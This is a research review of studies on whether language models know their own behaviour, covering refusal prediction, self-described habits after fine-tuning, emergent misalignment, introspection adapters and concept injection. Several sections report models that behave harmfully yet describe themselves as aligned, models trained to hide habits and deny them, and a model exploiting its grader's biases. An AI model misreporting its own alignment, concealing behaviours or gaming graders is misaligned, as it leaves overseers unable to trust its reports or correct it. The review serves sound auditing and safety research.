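*Sensitivity*, *d*′, measures how well the forecasts separate the two kinds of request. The *criterion*, *c*, is negative if the model leans towards predicting refusal. If *H* is 95% and *F* is 10%, *d*′ is 2.9 and *c* is −0.18.

| Model | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
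| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama separated the two kinds of request about as well as the Claude models did, but it predicted far too many refusals.

The study doesn't show that any of this knowledge is about the particular model, because it included no forecasts by another model and no questions about AI systems in general. By a rough calculation, someone who knew only how harmful each request was, and predicted refusal for the top two of the five levels, would be right about 93% of the time. That would match Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and exceed GPT-5.2's. The calculation uses Gondil's figures for the middle level of harm, where models refused only 0.3% of requests, and the next level up, where they refused 57%. It assumes that they answered everything at the two mildest levels and refused everything at the most harmful one.

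Requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not others are a better test of self-prediction. Each request appeared in three versions, so a model could refuse none, one, two or all of them. This is why Gondil found almost no requests that models refused about half the time. Where a model refused one or two versions, a forecast that ignored the wording could be right on at most two of the three, or 67%. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 75% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 78% to 79%, and GPT-5.2 on 66% to 69%. The Claude models may therefore have been able to predict, to some extent, which wordings they would refuse, though each had fewer than 40 such requests.

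Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%. A model can correctly predict what it will do and still be marked wrong because the researcher defines refusal differently.

### Which change would alter the decision

A model can also explain a decision by giving a *self-generated counterfactual*, a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. If a clinician asks what would make the rating low, the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough.

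*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, tests models' claims about which changes to a case would alter their decisions. A counterfactual is valid if the model changes its decision when given the altered case in a new conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would alter the decision. Minimality is hard to check in ordinary text, so the researchers built three small tables of cases and had each of seven models classify every row, which gave them each model's complete decision boundary.

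When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all replies were valid, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. When it asked for the smallest change that would work, the replies were rarely valid, because the changes were too small. According to Mayne's summary of the study, the most capable models did only slightly better than weaker ones.

A model doesn't need self-knowledge to suggest a large change that would alter its decision. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could guess that a blood pressure of 80 would move the patient out of the high-risk group, whichever model made the decision. Finding the point where a particular model's decision changes requires information about that model, and the models failed to find this point in their replies. Their written reasoning didn't include testing candidate cases by predicting how they would classify each one, and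 telling them to do so made no significant difference.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark with both kinds of question. It has nine tasks for all models and a tenth for open ones, with prompts about maths, coding, safety and social bias. In some tasks the model predicts whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer, how likely that is, or which of three edits is most likely to do it. In others it estimates its accuracy, predicts how often its output will have a certain feature, or proposes an edit of its own. The benchmark measures only whether reports match behaviour and isn't designed to distinguish privileged access from general knowledge.

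In one maths problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The task is to find their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. An edited prompt adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one pound less than the calculation gives. Given this note, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 622 in all ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in nine and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked in advance whether the note would change their answer, all three models said no and explained that they would trust the arithmetic. Judged by what each model did in most of its attempts, only Claude predicted correctly.

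In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict how often its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. It predicted 92% of the time, explaining that one of them was the idiomatic choice, but its solution called one in only one attempt out of five. This prediction seems to have come from knowledge of how people usually write code.

A raw score can be misleading, because a model whose answers rarely change can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore define skill as

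skill = score − score of the best simple rule

where the rule uses only the model's overall behaviour, such as its most common outcome, and ignores the particular prompt. The best of the 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. The researchers compare this with a maximum of 1, but skill can't exceed 1 minus the rule's score. If the rule scores 0.95, even perfect forecasts have a skill of 0.05. The models' forecasts are therefore better than 0.147 makes them sound, though clearly far from perfect.

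The researchers also varied the prompt, testing six models on five of the tasks with the standard question, a paraphrase, a version that asked for plain text instead of JSON, and a version that added or withheld information such as the correct answer. The average score stayed between 0.789 and 0.809. It varied more on the task of choosing between three edits, from 0.862 for the paraphrase to 0.922 for the standard wording. Individual forecasts could still have changed in both directions while the average stayed steady, as can happen with accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

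Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the average skill of three open models, with some improvement on tasks they hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning on example answers, the method Binder and colleagues used, didn't transfer reliably between tasks.

Models trained to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage in self-prediction when compared with each other. The type of question may explain the difference from the original experiment. The second letter of a response depends on exactly which word the model would choose, so knowing about other models helps little. Whether a misleading note will change an answer depends more on how convincing the note is, and a more capable model may judge that better, whichever model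 reads the note.

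## Self-descriptions after fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

A correct self-description proves little if the model behaves like every other assistant, as Blandfort and Pawar found with exam accuracy. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model to have a habit they choose. They measure whether the model has learned the habit, then ask about it in a new conversation that contains no examples. A description that changes with the behaviour passes the test of tracking. If few assistants have the habit, a correct description is also evidence of self-specificity, because a model relying on general knowledge of AI would give the wrong answer.

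### Naming a habit learned from examples

A model shows *behavioural self-awareness* when it describes a tendency it acquired in training without seeing examples of it in the prompt. Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Tell Me About Yourself*, where they fine-tuned models in three settings. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe and reuse these settings in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In the first, the model learns to gamble, for example by taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In the second, it learns to write code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game called Make Me Say, in which it tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself or letting the person guess the aim.

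The training examples showed the habit but never described it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the gambling model answered "Risk-seeking" when later asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on flawed code could state "The code I write is insecure".

Researchers disagree about whether these answers require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that the risk-seeking model must have used privileged access to its internals. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) also allow the possibility that training a model to take risks trains it to call itself risk-seeking. Ordinary text closely links the behaviour with the label, so strengthening one could strengthen the other without introspection.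 A better test would use a behaviour that has no familiar label.

### Preferences drawn at random

Plunkett and colleagues invented such habits by drawing numbers at random. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and five attributes to consider. Each attribute got a random weight *ω*ᵢ between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option *o* with the higher score:

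score(*o*) = Σ *ω*ᵢ*o*ᵢ

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −90 for floor area, and two condos differ only in that one scores 1 on both attributes and the other 0. The scores are −30 and 0, so Macbeth takes the smaller condo with the lower ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimated weights correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50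 for GPT-4o-mini.

Common sense can't explain this result, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models might still have kept some of their ordinary preferences, which they could guess by common sense. To check, the researchers asked the models without fine-tuning the same questions, and those reports correlated with the weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, since no conversation contained both choices and reports.

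These controls don't show how the models produced accurate reports. All the choices were made for characters, so a model could have learned Macbeth's tastes from examples, as a reader might from a novel, and used that knowledge both to choose for him and to describe him. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, and accept that fine-tuning may have instilled accurate reporting as a side effect. Comparing the model with a second one trained on its choices, as Binder and colleagues did, would show whether its reports contain any information that the choices don't.

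Further training on examples of correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation that researchers have observed in people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about characters that had never appeared in fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The control does not apply to these characters, because the models chose by their ordinary ideas of what such a character would like, and another model might guess those equally well.

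*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Only the largest showed signs of reporting the random preferences faithfully, and only late in training. By one late checkpoint, its score on the choices had improved modestly to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its reports had risen sharply to 0.83, though nobody had trained it to report. If learning the behaviour were enough to produce an accurate description, the two scores should have risen together. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, the effect appeared five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in an unfaithful one. They suggest that a model can report a preference only once training has moved that preference to the right place in the network.

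### Models made harmful and then repaired

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful or incorrect data. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues described in a separate paper, models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is useful for testing whether a model's self-descriptions track its behaviour because the change is large and unwelcome, and because an assistant's usual self-description would contradict it.

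In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained each misaligned model on correct answers or secure code to realign it. To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, sampled ten responses to each, and counted only the most harmful response for each prompt.

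They asked for self-ratings in four ways:

- a choice between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful"
- a number from 0 to 10
- agreement with a statement on a five-point scale
- a rule that, for example, harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, followed by an unrelated question

The self-rating is the average over these formats and six pairs of traits. In the table, both measures run from 0 (harmless or aligned) to 1, and each cell lists the values for the original, misaligned and realigned models, in that order.

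| Training data and model | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.07 / 0.80 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.08 / 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.02 / 0.67 / 0.26 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.07 / 0.73 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.65 / 0.14 |
| Code, full | 0.07 / 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.51 / 0.14 |
| Code, mini | 0.08 / 0.56 / 0.32 | 0.02 / 0.28 / 0.29 |
| Code, nano | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.09 / 0.35 / 0.23 |

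Across all 15 models, self-assessed and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. The full-size models' self-ratings rose and fell with how harmfully they behaved.

The smaller trivia models' self-ratings matched their behaviour poorly. Retraining barely repaired their behaviour, but their self-ratings mostly recovered. The realigned nano trivia model and the realigned full code model both rated their own harmfulness at 0.14, but their measured harmfulness was 0.60 and 0.17 respectively. Among the misaligned code models, the mini version was the most harmful but rated itself the least harmful.

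Much of the correlation comes from the gap between the three original models and the three misaligned trivia models, which lie near opposite ends of both scales. Among the other nine, the rank correlation calculated from the table is only about 0.23. Nine models is a small sample, and dropping the extremes weakens any correlation, but developers are most likely to need help with the models in the middle. The self-rating can be used to detect that a model has gone badly wrong, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a repair has worked.

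Part of the mismatch may come from how harm was measured. A model that gives one harmful response in ten to a prompt is scored as harmful on that prompt, yet it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless. The self-ratings also depended on the answer format. The misaligned trivia models rated themselves worst when choosing between two words and best when giving a number. Averaging the four formats hides this variation.

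*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. A single harmfulness score can't capture these differences, and neither can a model's single rating of itself from "good" to "evil".

### Harmful models that identify as aligned

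Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a clearer failure by varying the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful material: risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, insecure code, and bad medical, security and legal advice. They then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

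The financial, sports and medical models chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. This matched their behaviour, as the most harmful of ten responses was rated harmful on 87% to 93% of prompts. The code, security and legal models chose the aligned description every time, but their harmful rates were 65%, 97% and 92%. Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models *coherent* and the other three *inverted*. Anyone relying on the security or legal model's self-description would therefore have judged one of the most harmful models in the study to be aligned.

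The researchers also showed each model one of its own responses beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The coherent models picked their own response 88% to 99% of the time when it was highly harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model, by contrast, picked its own response 97% of the time when it was low-harm and only 14% of the time when it was high-harm.

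These figures are a poor measure of self-recognition, because the original Qwen was made to write a harmful alternative to each harmless response and a harmless alternative to each harmful one. Every pair therefore had one harmless text and one harmful text, and the insecure-code model chose the harmless text 97% of the time when it was its own and 86% of the time when it wasn't. It seems to have chosen the answer that a good assistant would give, much as judges asked to find their own text sometimes pick the text they think best.

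The inverted models' self-descriptions changed a little. On the four-format self-rating, they scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The two-system question did not detect this shift at all because it forces a choice, and a model that has moved a third of the way still chooses "aligned". A developer would need the original model for comparison to notice the change.

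Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, but less sharply. The coherent models identified as misaligned in 76% to 95% of cases, and the inverted ones identified as aligned in 86% to 99%. The insecure-code result needs more caution than the others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, insecure code has caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. Weckauff and colleagues used a general version. Their measure, the worst of ten responses to provocative prompts, is easier to fail than the usual test. The results for the security and legal models don't depend on this point.

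When the models predicted how harmful a judge would find their response to a particular question, the two groups no longer differed. All six overestimated the harm in their harmless responses and underestimated it in their harmful ones, even when shown the response. A forecaster who couldn't tell harmful responses from harmless ones and guessed near the middle would make the same errors.

### Answering in character

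The *persona selection model*, a theory by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that Weckauff and colleagues discuss, could explain why a harmful model would describe itself as harmful. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that post-training selects one of them. On this theory, fine-tuning on bad medical advice is evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who gives bad advice, so the model shifts towards malicious characters in general. When someone then asks whether it is misaligned, it answers as such a character would. The answer, like the bad advice, comes from imitating a character, so the model doesn't need access to its internal states to give it.

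This explains the coherent models well, and also why realignment changes both behaviour and self-rating, since restoring the old character restores its old answers. The inverted models are harder to explain. If they adopted a deceitful character, they would naturally claim to be aligned, but then the theory is compatible with either answer, and we can tell which character a model adopted only from the answer it gave.

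Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some training data strengthens harmful traits without much affecting the traits that govern self-description. To look for this separation, they computed two directions in the model's activations. The first is the average activation for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones. The second is the average for replies in which the model rated itself misaligned minus the average for replies in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero. A probe trained to detect harmful responses did not reliably predict self-ratings, or vice versa.

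This is only weak evidence for the separation. As with the confidence probes of Miao and Ungar, chance alone would give a similarity close to zero. The researchers also averaged the activations over the whole reply, and a self-rating often contains only the verdict, so the self-rating direction may mostly encode the word or number the model was writing. Most importantly, the directions were nearly orthogonal in all six models, so separate encoding may permit a mismatch between behaviour and self-description, but it can't explain why only three of the models had one.

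A further experiment gives better evidence because it changed models' self-ratings with little change in their behaviour. The researchers trained models on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the harmful financial, sports or medical data. These models rated themselves more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful data, but gave almost the same share of harmful responses. Training in the opposite order lowered both measures. A self-rating can therefore depend on what a model has learned to say about AI, even when its behaviour towards users stays the same.

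Self-descriptions can also transfer a trait to another model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4.1 model that became misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Its self-reports changed and were generally inconsistent. When the researchers fine-tuned an unmodified GPT-4.1 on those reports, it became misaligned at slightly higher rates than the model that wrote them. Reports from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect, so the misaligned model's reports evidently contained traces of its altered character. They may not have described it accurately, since earlier work has shown that models can pass on traits through text that never mentions them.

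### One direction can be enough

If self-description follows from a change of character, a very simple change to the network might produce it. Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest one. They used *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, beside them:

*h* = (*W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*)*x*

Here *x* is the input to a layer, *h* is its output and *α* is a fixed scaling factor. The rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 1, *Ax* is a single number and *B* is a single direction, so this *adapter* can only shift the layer's output along that direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

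A rank-1 adapter in one layer produced almost as many answers showing awareness of the trained habit as rank-32 adapters throughout the network. The table gives the share of such answers. The last column is for a *steering vector*, which is simpler still because it adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input.

| Trained habit | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | Steering vector |
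|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a single-layer adapter trained on risky choices seemed to learn a steering vector. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests from this finding that a model's knowledge of its fine-tuned behaviour comes partly from an introspective mechanism, like the one that may let a model notice a concept that experimenters inject into its activations.

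A constant push towards risk could explain the risky-choice results more simply. It would make the model gamble and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without either output depending on the other. The word game fits this explanation less well, because a crude push towards "ring" would make the model say the word during play. The random weights of Plunkett and colleagues fit it worst, since one constant push could hardly encode 500 separate numbers.

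The directions for risk and those for insecure code had little in common, with cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19. A vector from one setting produced awareness of the other habit in only 10% to 22% of answers. Bozoukov and colleagues found no general self-awareness that fine-tuning switches on, and suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for each context.

### Adapters trained to elicit self-reports

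Most fine-tuned models don't describe their new habits unprompted. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to report them. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, giving each a known habit, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or making mistakes only when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained a single adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it describe its own habit. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

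One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and are trained to deny them. With ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the habit 59% of the time using the adapter and 53% using the next-best tool. A model trained to exploit its grader's biases described 16 of its 52 known habits with the adapter, but only two without it. Its descriptions never included the aim behind the habits, which was to get high scores.

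Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. A rank-1 adapter in one layer of Qwen3-14B achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that little has to be added. But Qwen models of every size described their habits less than 10% of the time without an adapter. The researchers don't claim that their method produces introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

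The adapter also tends to describe one of the habits it was trained to report when a model has none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured how serious this is, using a version of the adapter for Qwen3-14B and eight fine-tuned models. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, each one five times, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the habit.

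The adapter's success rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 across the fine-tuned models, even for similar habits. It was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for one that switches to French entirely. It was also 1.00 for a model that answers in the format of a computer terminal. Both perfect scores may overstate the adapter's ability, because the default data split suggests that those habits were in its training set. Where the success rate was 0.00, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described a different habit.

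The result also depended on how the habit had been trained. With different LoRA settings for the model that inserts French phrases, success dropped from 1.00 to 0.10. This is a distribution shift in the training recipe, which a user questioning the finished model could not see. In one version of the model that switches to French, the adapter reduced the share of questions for which the model described its habit from 27% to 13%.

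Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model. They run the model on its own fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts, take the difference between the average activations, and train the adapter to keep the activations close to that difference while the model answers questions about itself. A second term in the training objective stops the model from performing the habit instead of describing it. Average success was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the shared adapter, and the share of answers describing a habit the model didn't have fell from 59% to 29%.

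They also tested whether the adapter's success tracks the model's behaviour by saving the model that switches to French at five points in its training and fitting a new adapter each time. The adapters scored at most 0.08 while the model was still poor at switching on cue, and above 0.50 once it had mostly learned the habit. An adapter that only paraphrased the training data should have succeeded from the start. The researchers found the direction themselves and trained the adapter to keep it active, so the result shows that a model can put such a signal into words but leaves open whether it would use the signal without that help.

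These reports identify the habit but not its trigger. The model that switches to French does so only when a particular marker appears in the prompt, and neither adapter recovered such triggers. Both often produced a false one, such as a greeting in Spanish. An auditor who tested that trigger could see normal behaviour and wrongly dismiss a report that was correct about the habit.

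## Tests of whether self-reports depend on internal states

Whether a fine-tuned model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking is introspecting depends partly on the definition of introspection, and researchers disagree about that.

### Competing standards

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a permissive standard, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan do not count this as introspection, because the description most likely imitates how human writers talk about their work.

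They do accept some cases in which a model infers its own sampling temperature, *T*. For each possible next token *v*, the network computes a score *z*ᵥ, and the system then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵥ = exp(*z*ᵥ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ/*T*)

The sum runs over every possible token *u*. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 98% at *T* = 0.5 and 73% at *T* = 2. A high temperature therefore produces odder text. The network computes its scores before they are divided by *T*, so the temperature can affect later activations only through the tokens already chosen. If a model correctly infers from odd phrasing in its own text that its temperature is high, Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

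Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and announces that they have a fever. The announcement is accurate and was caused by the fever, but anyone could have read the thermometer. Under their own standard, introspection must yield information about an internal state more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

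In one test of temperature reports, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. On sentences from the two ends of the temperature range, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

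All these judgements were about as accurate as guessing, so they also fail Comșa and Shanahan's accuracy requirement. The two standards give different results only when the judgement is correct. A model that correctly inferred a high temperature from its own garbled prose would meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard but not Song and colleagues', because another model could have made the same inference from that prose.

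Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require both privileged access and *second-order computation*, which means the report must come from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and it would meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion. It would also meet Song and colleagues' criterion if an outsider needed more computation to find the alteration. Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection, because the rule reacts to the activations without representing anything about them. Nor would they count Binder and colleagues' models as introspective if those models predict their responses only by simulating them.

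They accept that looser notions of introspection exist and are easier to satisfy, so part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. The comparison with an outsider matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a self-report, because if any reader of the text could have produced the report, asking the model doesn't reduce the outside checking needed.

### Grammar judgements and a model's own probabilities

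Linguists ask people whether a sentence sounds right and treat the answers as evidence of what those people unconsciously know about grammar. Researchers can ask a language model the same question and compare its answer with the probability it gives the sentence. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this comparison for 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters.

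They used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's direct preference between sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

Δdirect = ln *P*(*S*₁) − ln *P*(*S*₂).

The researchers also asked about the sentences in eight different wordings, with "1" and "2" as the permitted answers. When the question presented both sentences, the model's stated preference was

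Δstated = ln *P*("1") − ln *P*("2"),

averaged over both orders of the sentences, with the sign reversed when *S*₂ came first. By either method, the models usually preferred the grammatical sentence. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

Even if a model's statements matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's, that wouldn't prove introspection, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. Llama's statements might fit Llama's probabilities better than Qwen's because any model similar to Llama would make the same statements. The researchers therefore correlated each model's stated preferences with every model's direct preferences, and tested whether models matched themselves better than similarity would predict. The most similar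 models they compared were copies of OLMo 2 that had started training from different random values.

They found no such advantage on the grammar questions or on a second set of questions about which word was more likely to come next. The grammar analysis used the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed enough for an advantage to show.

This is good evidence that these models don't use their sentence probabilities to answer grammar questions, though their answers could still reflect some other internal state. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, asking was more accurate than comparing sentence probabilities, so the answers evidently draw on knowledge that those probabilities don't fully capture. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues' models needed.

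### Injecting a concept into the activations

When a researcher creates the internal state, there is no doubt about what a correct report would be. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic uses this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. His method, *concept injection*, has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record the activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of dust.
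2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
3. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations at that layer, from just before the trial until the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing. The visible prompt is the same in both cases.
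4. Have another model grade the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

The design reflects four criteria, including accuracy, grounding and internality. *Accuracy* means that the model's description of its state is true. *Grounding* means that the state causally affects the description, so a different state would have led to a different description. *Internality* means that this influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it has finished doesn't meet this criterion.

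The fourth criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to test. Lindsey requires the model to register a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. He therefore asks the model whether it notices an injected thought, since a bias towards a particular word doesn't directly produce a "yes". He regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

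Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The production Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate at about 3%, so the successes aren't just random claims of detection. The pretrained models that Lindsey tested did no better than their false-positive rates.

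Weak injections often went undetected, while very strong ones made the replies incoherent. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and then added that the ocean was calm, so the concept had affected the text without leading to a correct report.

To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors also had less effect than concept vectors. Even at a much greater strength, random vectors led the model to report an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials.

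The wording of the question affected the results. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Labels that the input gives away

Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can also learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. They trained a probe on the activations a model produced as it processed short descriptions of right and wrong actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They then split the probe's scores into two groups, which served as labels. The model could predict the labels of new sentences when its prompt included some labelled examples.

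The model might succeed by recognising that the labels separate good actions from bad ones. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The probe then measured an arbitrary property of the activations, which a model with general access to its activations could in principle still learn to report. The model's accuracy dropped to nearly what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

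In another version of the experiment, the labels came from the main directions in which the activations vary, and no moral labels were used. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained probes on the *input embeddings*, the fixed numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. These probes predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, without access to activations from later layers.

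They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models predicted whether a remembered fact or a false statement in the prompt had more influence on their activations. For example, a prompt might name Rome as the capital of France when the model has learned that it is Paris. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the answer at least as accurately as the models did. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe's accuracy on the two kinds of label was 57% and 50%, while the model's was 48% and 42%.

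These controls remove the reason for thinking that the models' reports drew on their activations, but they don't show that the models lack access to those activations. The test with shuffled labels is also demanding, because a model might be able to report some of its states but not an arbitrary mixture of thousands of activation values, just as a person can report a headache but not the firing rates of a random set of neurons.

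Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations when asked to imitate a label. But a model can change its activations by writing a kinder or crueller sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by having the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, based on a probe of its activations, and an instruction to maximise the score. Nothing in the prompt revealed what the score measured.

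A model that could control the measured state should have raised the probe's output when the score rewarded positive sentiment and lowered it when the score rewarded negative sentiment. In the test on film-review sentences, the output drifted upwards under both kinds of feedback and under random scores. Across four models and three datasets, some differences were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, which would make it harder for a model to learn from the scores.

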